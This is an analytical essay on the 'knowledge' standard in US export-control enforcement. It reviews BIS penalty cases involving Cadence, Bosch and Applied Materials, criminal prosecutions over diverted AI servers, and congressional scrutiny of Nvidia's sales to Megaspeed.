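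BIS didn't need to prove knowledge for those 56 sales and loans, because supplying a listed university without a license is a violation regardless of knowledge. It did need to prove knowledge for Cadence's later transfer of CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a related company that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence made the transfer after its American lawyers found the red flags during stricter checks in September 2020 and stopped sales to CSCC. An employee described the two companies as "the same customer", and Cadence's deputy general counsel at the time wrote that "we also know they are related". BIS charged the transfer under General Prohibition Ten because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were unlawful. A server maker that discovered its Japanese customer was a front could make the same mistake by reassigning the servers to a sister company.

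Cadence also asked CSCC for a letter of assurance in January 2019. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know* (2025) concludes that such assurances cannot overcome red flags without further checks. That is a fair reading, although Cadence's employees had so much contrary evidence that the letter could hardly have helped.

### Companies that knew the customer but misunderstood the law

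Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a California supplier of power chips, always knew that its customer was Huawei, so the question was whether it knew that its shipments were illegal. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. Alpha and Omega's chips were made abroad and could fall outside the EAR if they never passed through the United States, but its American employees sent samples to China for Huawei to test.

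According to BIS's *Order Relating to Alpha and Omega Semiconductor Incorporated*, the company's outside lawyers warned it in draft guidance around June 16, 2019 that it could not supply Huawei with anything sent from or through the United States, even a foreign-made chip. Alpha and Omega did not pass the guidance on to its employees or find out whether they were making such shipments. BIS charged the four shipments made before the guidance under section 764.2(a) and the 11 made afterward under section 764.2(e). The company agreed to pay $4.25 million in a settlement that BIS announced on July 2, 2025.

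BIS did not identify anyone at Alpha and Omega who had both read the guidance and known about the later shipments. If nobody had, the charge depends on combining what different employees knew. Courts disagree about that approach, and one might have rejected it here. BIS would have a stronger case if whoever received the guidance suspected that samples were leaving the United States and chose not to ask.

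In other cases, a company knew who its customer was but made a mistake about the law, and BIS did not charge it with acting with knowledge. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary helped local suppliers deliver $2.85 million of equipment to a Beijing factory owned by SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. The subsidiary knew SMIC was the end user, but BIS accepted that the subsidiary "did not appreciate" that US rules covered deliveries inside China. BIS brought 13 charges of causing or aiding a violation, and Exyte paid a $1.5 million penalty. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* dates the penalty order to January 7, 2026.

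Applied Materials, a California maker of chipmaking equipment, made a much more expensive mistake. In September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a license to supply certain equipment to SMIC. The company applied for licenses, but it also sped up a plan to start building the machines in Massachusetts, finish them in South Korea and ship them to SMIC from there. A manager wrote that the company needed to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Its export staff believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and so made them foreign products. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR.

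BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* contains 54 charges of unlicensed reexports, two charges of attempting them, and no charge of acting with knowledge. The company had to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) described the penalty as the statutory maximum and the second-highest it had ever imposed. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) refers to "evidence of active evasion", but in the order BIS calls the company's legal theory a "misunderstanding". The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

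The two attempt charges are somewhat surprising because both sides in *Dart* had accepted that an attempted violation requires knowledge or intent. Applied Materials intended to make the shipments but, by BIS's own account, believed they were lawful.

Coastal PVA Technology, a small California company that makes brushes for cleaning silicon wafers, had no formal export compliance procedures. It sold $400,088 worth of brushes and related products to two SMIC companies, mostly through distributors. A senior executive told BIS that Coastal had not known such sales needed a license, according to Kharon (2026). Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) reports that BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty on April 13, 2026 and suspended it because the company could not afford to pay. Neither account mentions a knowledge charge.

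The wording of General Prohibition Ten leaves open whether a person must know about the license requirement to have knowledge of a violation. These orders suggest that the person must, though BIS has not stated this as a principle. BIS charged Alpha and Omega with knowledge only after the company's lawyers had explained the rule. It did not charge Exyte or Applied Materials with knowledge, although both knew who was getting the goods.

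### The warnings Bosch received

The case of the German manufacturer Robert Bosch is harder to fit into this pattern. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and software made in Europe and elsewhere outside the United States. BIS's 2020 rule on Huawei required a license if the production equipment was made with certain US technology. A Bosch compliance employee confused this rule with the rule on US content and told managers that they needed no license.

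BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes four years of signs that the advice was wrong. In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch warned that supplying Huawei with products it had worked on might be prohibited. Bosch sent a general reply, and the supplier pointed out that the reply did not address the new rule. Bosch's purchasing staff did nothing further. Also that September, a compliance specialist in the United States asked for details of the production equipment, and a senior manager replied that he hoped "the quest for information is not needed from our side".

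In 2023 another potential supplier refused to let Bosch sell its chips to Huawei, citing a large BIS penalty against the disk drive maker Seagate. A Bosch manager concluded that the supplier was unsuitable. Bosch employees also signed promises not to supply companies with a "footnote 1" designation on the Entity List, and later said they hadn't realized Huawei was one of them.

BIS brought all 109 charges against Bosch under section 764.2(a), although it could have argued that at least one manager consciously disregarded known facts. Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36.2 million. It had disclosed the violations itself and cooperated, which may have helped it avoid a knowledge charge. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the case as one of "non-willful compliance mistakes". According to BIS, its head of export enforcement, David Peters, nevertheless criticized Bosch for failing to show the "increased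 vigilance" that the agency expected.

The Huawei rule applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that Huawei was a party to the transaction, and Bosch clearly knew that it was. BIS did not have to show that Bosch knew about the production equipment or understood the rule.

The same rule applied to Seagate, which settled for $300 million on April 19, 2023. Thompson Hine's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei* (2023) describes this as BIS's largest standalone administrative penalty. According to BIS, Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million disk drives while its competitors declined to make similar sales, and repeatedly extended Huawei's credit, by more than $1 billion in total. The competitors' decisions might have made Seagate doubt its own reading of the rule. But WTTL's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations* reports that BIS alleged 429 instances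 of "prohibited conduct", its usual label for charges under section 764.2(a).

### The Senate's criticism

A Senate subcommittee criticized BIS in December 2024 for never having imposed "significant penalties" on companies that knew there was a high probability of a violation. *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say*, an Export Compliance Daily article about Alpha and Omega, quotes the criticism. Michael Huneke told the publication that the Alpha and Omega penalty was not based on the high-probability theory. He thought BIS had included the high-probability language to prepare companies for a later case that relied on it.

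Cadence settled a few weeks later. Hughes Hubbard, where Huneke practices, argues that the Cadence settlement and the $5.8 million penalty of August 2024 "directly answer" the criticism. They answer part of it. The August 2024 penalty was small and came before the subcommittee's report, but Cadence's $95.3 million penalty was significant, and Cadence admitted 57 charges that rested on the full definition of knowledge.

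BIS hasn't shown in these cases that it will impose a large penalty on a company that strongly suspected a violation and deliberately avoided confirming it. Cadence's employees visited the university's campus and wrote its name on invitations. TE's salespeople used code numbers for customers they could identify. BIS could probably have proved actual knowledge in both cases, so it had little need to rely on the high-probability wording. The later orders against Exyte, Applied Materials and Bosch include no charge of acting with knowledge.

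### How care affects the penalty

A seller's inquiries affect the size of the penalty even when BIS doesn't need to prove knowledge. BIS's penalty guidelines, in a supplement to part 766 of the EAR, require it to decide whether a case is "egregious". The main considerations are whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how aware it was of the conduct, and how much the violation harmed the aims of the controls. Awareness is broader here than in the definition of knowledge, because BIS can consider whether a company should reasonably have known what was happening if it had exercised reasonable due diligence. The objective test that BIS failed to add to the definition in 2004 therefore already applies when it sets a penalty.

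The starting figure also depends on whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. For a single unlawful shipment worth $60 million, the guidelines produce these figures:

| | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $30 million | Up to $60 million |
| Egregious | Up to $60 million | Up to $120 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for the company's compliance program, its efforts to fix the problem, its cooperation, and whether BIS would probably have granted a license. A server maker that investigated its customer and was deceived by forged documents would have a good argument for the top row. One that ignored an unexplained payment and an empty building could end up in the bottom row, even if BIS never charged it with knowledge.

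The recent penalties are consistent with this scheme. Bosch paid exactly half the value of its sales to Huawei, the figure for a disclosed, non-egregious case. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, which implies that BIS considered the case egregious even though it described the company's belief as mistaken. The company had received a letter from BIS about this customer and had reorganized its production to keep supplying it. Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer interviewed by Kharon, thought BIS was showing that it would seek high penalties where there was "no real mitigation", partly because large companies pay little attention to small penalties.

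Self-disclosure also helped Exyte, whose penalty was $1.5 million when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave TE a "significant reduction" for its disclosure, cooperation and remedial measures. TE's penalty was about a fifth of the roughly $29 million BIS could have imposed by applying the fixed maximum to each of 79 violations.

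Having a compliance department is not enough to earn a low penalty. Applied Materials had applied for more than 1,100 export licenses, and its system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but its staff overrode the blocks whenever a shipment passed their mistaken test. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of the period its US export controls team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part-time. BIS blamed Bosch's violations on this lack of expertise and staff.

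### Whether BIS has penalized a failure to inquire

BIS did not penalize a chip or server maker solely for failing to inquire in any of these cases. The cases against Alpha and Omega and against Bosch come closest, since both companies sell chips and BIS criticized both for not following up on warnings. But BIS penalized them for shipping without a license, and both knew the goods were going to Huawei. None of the cases involved an AI chip designer or server maker that was deceived about who would receive its products.

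A case against the Taiwanese foundry TSMC might have tested that situation. Press reports in 2025 described a US inquiry into chips TSMC had made for another customer, which matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. They put the possible penalty at $1 billion or more. The outcome is unclear, and Kharon's review of BIS's chip cases from January to April 2026 does not mention a settlement with TSMC.

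| Company and settlement date | BIS penalty | Charges of acting with knowledge | Main facts cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier Research, December 2013 | $500,000 | 1 of 51 | Export coordinator falsified license information; no audits |
| Seagate, April 2023 | $300 million | None reported | Sold disk drives to Huawei after competitors had declined |
| TE Connectivity, August 2024 | $5.8 million | 54 of 79 | Salespeople hid customers behind code numbers |
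| Alpha and Omega, July 2025 | $4.25 million | 11 of 15 | Did not pass on its lawyers' warning about shipments to Huawei |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $95.3 million | 57 of 61 | Employees knew that the customer was linked to a listed university |
| Exyte, January 2026 | $1.5 million | None of 13 | Did not realize that US rules covered deliveries inside China |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $252.5 million | None of 56 | Used a customs test that is not in the EAR |
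| Coastal PVA, April 2026 | $1.7 million, suspended | None reported | No formal compliance procedures; unaware of the license requirement |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $36.2 million | None of 109 | Relied on mistaken advice despite suppliers' warnings |

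## Criminal cases and testimony over diverted AI servers

BIS's penalty cases involved disk drives, sensors, design software and chipmaking equipment, so the best evidence on AI servers comes from criminal prosecutions and testimony to Congress. In November 2026 the government counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

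Much of this evidence is untested. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause to indict. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, but mainly about the person who enters it. Lying to Congress is a crime, but honestly failing to remember is not, and no judge rules on whose account is right.

### Smugglers and resellers

In 2025 the Justice Department announced several cases against resellers and middlemen. The largest of the three described below was Operation Gatekeeper, which federal prosecutors in Texas made public on December 8.

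| Case | Goods | Defendants | Status when announced | Evidence offered of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Charged by complaint | Messages on their phones about evading US export law |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs, plus attempted exports of newer models | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen | Indicted | False statements about the destination; no license application |
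| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs, exported or intended for export | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global; Benlin Yuan; Fanyue Gong | Hsu and Hao Global had pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong faced charges | False shipping papers; an alleged agreement not to mention China |

Prosecutors in these cases hardly need the high-probability standard, because someone who hides a destination generally knows what it is. Hiding it from the authorities is also good evidence of willfulness. Prosecutors accused Yuan, who ran a Virginia technology company whose parent company is in Beijing, of agreeing that inspectors should not say the goods were going to China.

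None of the defendants was a chip designer or a major server maker. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors alleged that buyers had lied about who would receive the chips. A supplier can be the victim of a false end-user statement and still have ignored signs that it was false. The government did not need to investigate what the suppliers suspected in order to convict the smugglers.

### The case against Super Micro's co-founder

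The largest prosecution involves people inside the supply chain. Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its former Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China.

Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, values the servers at about $2.5 billion and reports that they contained Nvidia's H200 and the more powerful B200. In the March indictment, prosecutors used the $2.5 billion figure for everything one company in Southeast Asia bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. They alleged that servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

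To prove knowledge, prosecutors relied on messages among the defendants and on false records that named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). By pleading guilty, Sun admitted joining a conspiracy, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew. Chang was a fugitive when the March indictment became public.

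On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes him as a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that Shao, Liaw, Chang and others diverted servers partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that was once an Nvidia customer. The new indictment charges three individuals, but not Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia.

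In March, prosecutors said the defendants had deceived Super Micro's compliance staff, among others. BIS could still attribute knowledge of the diversion to the company if Liaw, a co-founder and board member, knew where the servers were going. It did the same with the knowledge of salespeople at TE Connectivity.

Super Micro could reply that the law does not attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer he is cheating. But that rule usually applies only when the employee acts entirely for his own benefit or someone else's, and these sales would have brought Super Micro revenue. The argument about Liaw's knowledge also depends on allegations that he disputes. BIS could bring a civil case without proving knowledge if it showed that China was the servers' ultimate destination when they left the United States.

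In a related case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of servers to China. If the manager knowingly helped with false papers as part of his job, Nvidia would have trouble arguing that nobody at the company knew about those exports. The indictment does not show that anyone more senior knew, and a Taiwanese court would not apply the EAR's definition of knowledge.

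### What Nvidia had been told about Megaspeed

The smuggling cases involve people who allegedly lied. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed are a better test of the definition of knowledge, because Nvidia says it did not believe there was any diversion, and no public document shows its executives agreeing to one.

In three years, Megaspeed went from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced US chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). One critic told CNN it was "incredibly hard" not to see a state-sponsored network for getting around export controls. Ganguly's *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (2026) used corporate records to link the company to past Chinese state investment.

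The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities asked the company late that year for records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Teter did not say which authority had asked. In May 2025, BIS requested a broad set of records on Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

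In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over as the lead agency in the criminal investigation.

A company cannot conclude from a request for records that its customer is a smuggler, because investigators also collect records to rule people out and may ask about a customer because of something another of the customer's suppliers did. But two requests about the same new and very large buyer would give most compliance departments reasonable suspicion, which is enough to trigger BIS's advice to inquire. Nvidia's shipments between the two requests, and the checks it made before each shipment, therefore matter a great deal.

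BIS apparently never took the stronger step of ordering Nvidia to get a license for sales to Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns". If officials kept their evidence to themselves, that helps Nvidia, because the definition of knowledge concerns facts known to the company.

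US officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Jensen Huang testified that he had received no government briefing about her and had learned of the suspicion from a recent newspaper article. The suspicion would have been a serious red flag for anyone at Nvidia who knew of it, though it would not by itself prove that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

### What the company says it checked

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Huang (2026) described a global compliance team that evaluates potential sales, does due diligence and looks for red flags. He said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. The company has also developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect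 smuggled chips.

These measures are better evidence of Nvidia's present policy than of how it vetted Megaspeed. Two reports are more specific. Teter described a post-shipment review of whether hardware had reached the destination and customer named in the sales papers. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had reviewed where Megaspeed installed its GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

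Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Huang had once claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She called this a lie because reporters had since traced some of the chips to Shanghai, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*. Huang's claim and the reporters' finding can both be true, because an operator can move chips after they are counted. A careful count that found every chip in place would be good evidence that Nvidia was not avoiding the facts, but if Nvidia found chips missing and kept selling, the count would be strong evidence against it.

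In an 11-hour interview with two House committees on December 1, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done or why it had stopped selling, according to the Republican majority's summary. A chief executive may well not know such things about one customer, even a large one. Because Huang could not supply these details, the important evidence must come from the company's records and compliance staff.

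### Applying the definition to Huang's statement

Huang told the Senate he believed Nvidia had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would divert them. He added he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China".

If this is true, he did not have positive knowledge. He also did not have substantial certainty, because a person who is practically sure that a customer will divert chips believes that it will.

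The high-probability standard is harder. "I did not believe it was happening" can mean "I believed it was not happening" or "I had not made up my mind". Only the first would meet the bribery law's exception for actual belief. A seller that thinks diversion is 80 percent likely but hopes it isn't happening does not have that belief. The EAR do not include the exception, so a sincere belief that Megaspeed was honest would be evidence that Huang was not aware of a high probability of diversion, but not an automatic defense.

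Huang was giving his opinion of what Nvidia believed, which does not settle what the company knew. The people who reviewed Megaspeed's chips may have had better information. If a compliance manager concluded in early 2025 that diversion was very likely, BIS could attribute that awareness to Nvidia even if nobody told Huang.

This is also why a conflict in the testimony may matter less for Nvidia than for Huang. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified on December 2 that he told Huang "right away" about the decision to block Megaspeed: "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Huang had said the day before, "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact." Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports both accounts. Whichever is right, Teter knew about the block and presumably why he wanted it. The conflict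 bears on Huang's credibility and on what he personally knew from June 2025 onward.

Information may also have failed to reach Teter. He believes that Huang withheld information from him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His belief does not show that the information concerned diversion. But if Huang knew something about Megaspeed that would have changed Teter's assessment, Nvidia could face the disputed question of whether a company knows something when each of its officers knows only part of it.

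Both sides can cite Nvidia's decision to block the buyer. Nvidia can point out that it acted on its doubts without an order from BIS. Critics can answer that those doubts must have been serious by June 2025 for Nvidia to turn away such a large buyer. But a company that follows BIS's guidance will block some customers without "knowing" that they are diverting anything. The reasons Nvidia recorded at the time would be far more informative.

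Huang's wording also leaves out some possible violations:

- He spoke of customers. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, and General Prohibition Ten would cover a sale to an honest server maker if Nvidia knew that the next buyer planned to divert those chips.
- He spoke of diversion to China. A sale to a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent could need a license even if the chips never left Singapore.
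- He spoke of what Nvidia believed. A company that arranged not to find out might have no belief at all.

Huang told Senator Ruben Gallego that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed, but "not because of ownership". As far as he recalled, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to the Decoding Fox News transcript of the hearing's third hour. The records Ganguly examined concern historical investment, which is different from having a parent company in China at the time of a sale. If Megaspeed did have such a parent when it received the chips, the exporter could be liable even if it sincerely believed otherwise.

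Given BIS's earlier position on cloud computing, Nvidia could also have known that Megaspeed had many Chinese tenants without knowing of a violation.

### The argument from a long supply chain

Huang told the Senate that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. According to Meeks, he had acknowledged for the first time in the House interview that some chips had been diverted. Huang explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which sell machines to data centers and cloud companies, and that "along the path there are sources of leakages".

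Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that these users were hard to identify "because obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is a strong argument about renters, since Nvidia has no contract with them and can't tell from a chip who will rent it later.

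The argument is weaker for Megaspeed. Jensen Huang met Alice Huang at the end of 2023, at an Nvidia dinner in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers. Nvidia later reviewed Megaspeed's installations and blocked it by name. Nvidia may have been unable to see who was using Megaspeed's machines, but it plainly knew who Megaspeed was and could ask it questions.

Critics also argue that Nvidia chose not to look. Gallego told Huang, "maybe you weren't looking at it", but added that Huang "knew something was going on". This comes close to accusing Huang of willful blindness, but Gallego cited no message or instruction showing that Huang had avoided information. Megaspeed's rapid growth and the public corporate records are good reasons why Nvidia should have asked questions, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone at the company thought.

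Fleet Intelligence gives the critics a better argument for the future, because if Nvidia can check where its chips are, it will find it harder to claim that it cannot see what happens further down the supply chain. Huang said that not every customer or country would accept the technology, so a refusal may have an innocent explanation, such as privacy or national security. The EAR also do not generally require a chipmaker to track chips after a sale. Teter testified that he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s it had shipped there ended up (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*).

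The chain argument is most doubtful after June 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the block (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Those chips could have come from server makers' existing stock, from resellers that Nvidia knew nothing about, or through suppliers that Nvidia was still selling to but had not told about the block. In the last case, Nvidia would need to explain why it did not pass on its doubts about Megaspeed. Even then, BIS would have to show that Nvidia was aware of a high probability that particular chips were going to Megaspeed and on to China.

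Affiliates raise a similar problem. The New York Times reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent press reports. Before June 2025, not knowing about an obscure affiliate might have been ordinary ignorance. Once Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed, the obvious next step was to ask about its affiliates, and deliberately not asking would be much harder to defend.

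### The facts that would decide the question

The presence of Nvidia chips in China does not by itself show what Nvidia knew. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a large Shanghai data center tied to Alice Huang. The chips' serial numbers could help show who bought them and when. BIS would then have to compare each sale date with what Nvidia had learned by then.

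| Fact | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and quantities of sales that reached Megaspeed | Nvidia must have had knowledge at the time of each sale | Press estimates; Huang could not recall the number of chips |
| Contents of the late-2024 records request | It may have described a specific suspicion | Teter's account that US authorities asked for records |
| Results of Nvidia's reviews | Missing chips would point to awareness; a complete count would help Nvidia | The purpose of the post-shipment review, and Huang's claim of a full count as Warren quoted it |
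| Reasons for the June 2025 block | They would show how likely Nvidia thought diversion was | Teter recommended it; Huang said ownership was not the reason |
| Any decision to limit questions or ignore answers | It would be evidence of willful avoidance or conscious disregard | Senators' accusations, but no such instruction has emerged |
| Letters from BIS naming Megaspeed | They would make ignorance much less believable | Nvidia denies that an "is informed" letter covered Megaspeed; its denial does not mention milder warnings |
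| Source of the chips imported after the block | Nvidia may have known that its buyers were still supplying Megaspeed | Bloomberg's total of $787 million |
| Megaspeed's ultimate parent on each date | A Chinese parent could make a license necessary without any diversion | Records of past Chinese state investment; Huang's recollection of a Singaporean owner |

The transcript of Teter's interview is 183 pages long, with redactions. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) announced its publication on December 7. The transcript is sworn evidence from the person who recommended the block, so it is probably the most useful public document on Nvidia's state of mind. But Teter is defending his own decisions as well as the company's, and internal emails from early 2025 would be more reliable than his memory.

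### Where the inquiries stand

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The indictment of Shao five days later named neither as a defendant. The investigation is not over. *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported new Justice Department subpoenas on the day of the hearing. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean prosecutors think the recipient committed a crime.

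Accounts of the Commerce Department's own inquiry conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Teter intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that this account comes mostly from unnamed officials, who said that Teter contacted investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The contact came two months after the block, so it doesn't show what Nvidia knew at the time of its earlier sales. It does suggest that Nvidia took the investigation seriously while Megaspeed was still importing its chips.

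Congress may obtain the missing documents before any court does. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has issued since January 1, 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear.

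## Whether the standard gives sellers reason to look

The missing records may show what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, but they won't settle the broader criticism that the knowledge standard discourages sellers from looking into their buyers. Under BIS guidance, a seller should investigate once it receives suspicious information. A seller that gathers little information about its buyers will have little to investigate, and BIS will have little evidence of what the seller knew. A competitor that checks ownership records and visits data centers will keep finding reasons to turn down sales.

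BIS's enforcement habits may also give sellers less reason to look. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, BIS reportedly hesitates to fine a company unless it can show that the company actually knew about the violation. If so, sellers have less to fear from the high-probability standard than its wording suggests. The penalties against Cadence and TE Connectivity fit this account, since employees at both companies plainly knew who their customers were.

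Lawfare also points out that TSMC reported its apparent violation to US authorities only after TechInsights, an independent research firm, found what looked like a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei product. By then millions of chips had gone to China. TSMC's own checks evidently hadn't stopped the orders, though this doesn't show that TSMC avoided learning the facts.

### What pushes a seller to look

Defenders of the standard can point to the ban on self-blinding, which works best against exporters and distributors. They normally receive customers' names, addresses and payments, and would have to change their routines to avoid seeing this information. The ban is weaker against a chip designer that has always sold through server makers and never collected it.

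Because of strict liability, anyone who ships a chip that needs a license has a direct reason to check, including a server maker whose Japanese customer conceals a parent company in Shanghai. But strict liability generally doesn't cover a chip designer that sells to a server maker in California, and it may not cover a server maker whose lawful buyer in Japan later sends the machines to China.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, and it can do so without proving knowledge, as Iran Air's suspension shows. This threat is serious for an established distributor or server maker that depends on American chips, but a front company set up for a single order can close and its owners can start another. BIS might also hesitate to cut off a leading chip designer because so many American and allied businesses rely on its products.

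Reputation matters most to the companies that strict liability tends to miss. At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain, and lawmakers of both parties rejected the explanation (Touchberry 2026, *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds," would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The timing suggests that public pressure can change a chip designer's behavior. But the pressure came long after the sales in question, and a little-known small distributor would hardly feel it.

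### A seller that counts only money

Suppose a seller has a profit margin of m on a sale worth V, and the chance of receiving the maximum civil penalty, 2V, is p. The seller's profit is mV and its expected penalty is 2pV, so it breaks even when p = m/2.

At a 10 percent margin, roughly that of a server assembler, the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of the penalty exceeds 5 percent. At a 70 percent margin, closer to a leading chip designer's gross margin, the threshold is 35 percent, so the same law deters the designer much less.

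Penalties are often below the maximum. If BIS sets the penalty at half the value of the sale, as it did with Bosch, a seller with a 70 percent margin profits even if it is certain to be caught, because it earns $70 and pays $50 on every $100 of sales.

The chance of a penalty depends on the seller's position in the chain. Suppose the authorities discover one in four sales that illegally end up with a Chinese-owned buyer. An exporter that needed a license then faces a 25 percent chance of a penalty, whether or not it checked the buyer. To penalize an upstream supplier, such as a chip designer selling to a server maker in the United States, BIS must also prove knowledge. If the supplier learned the truth and sold anyway, assume BIS can always prove knowledge from the supplier's files, so the chance is again 25 percent. If the supplier never looked, assume BIS can prove knowledge in only one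 case in ten. The chance then falls to 2.5 percent, below the break-even point for either margin.

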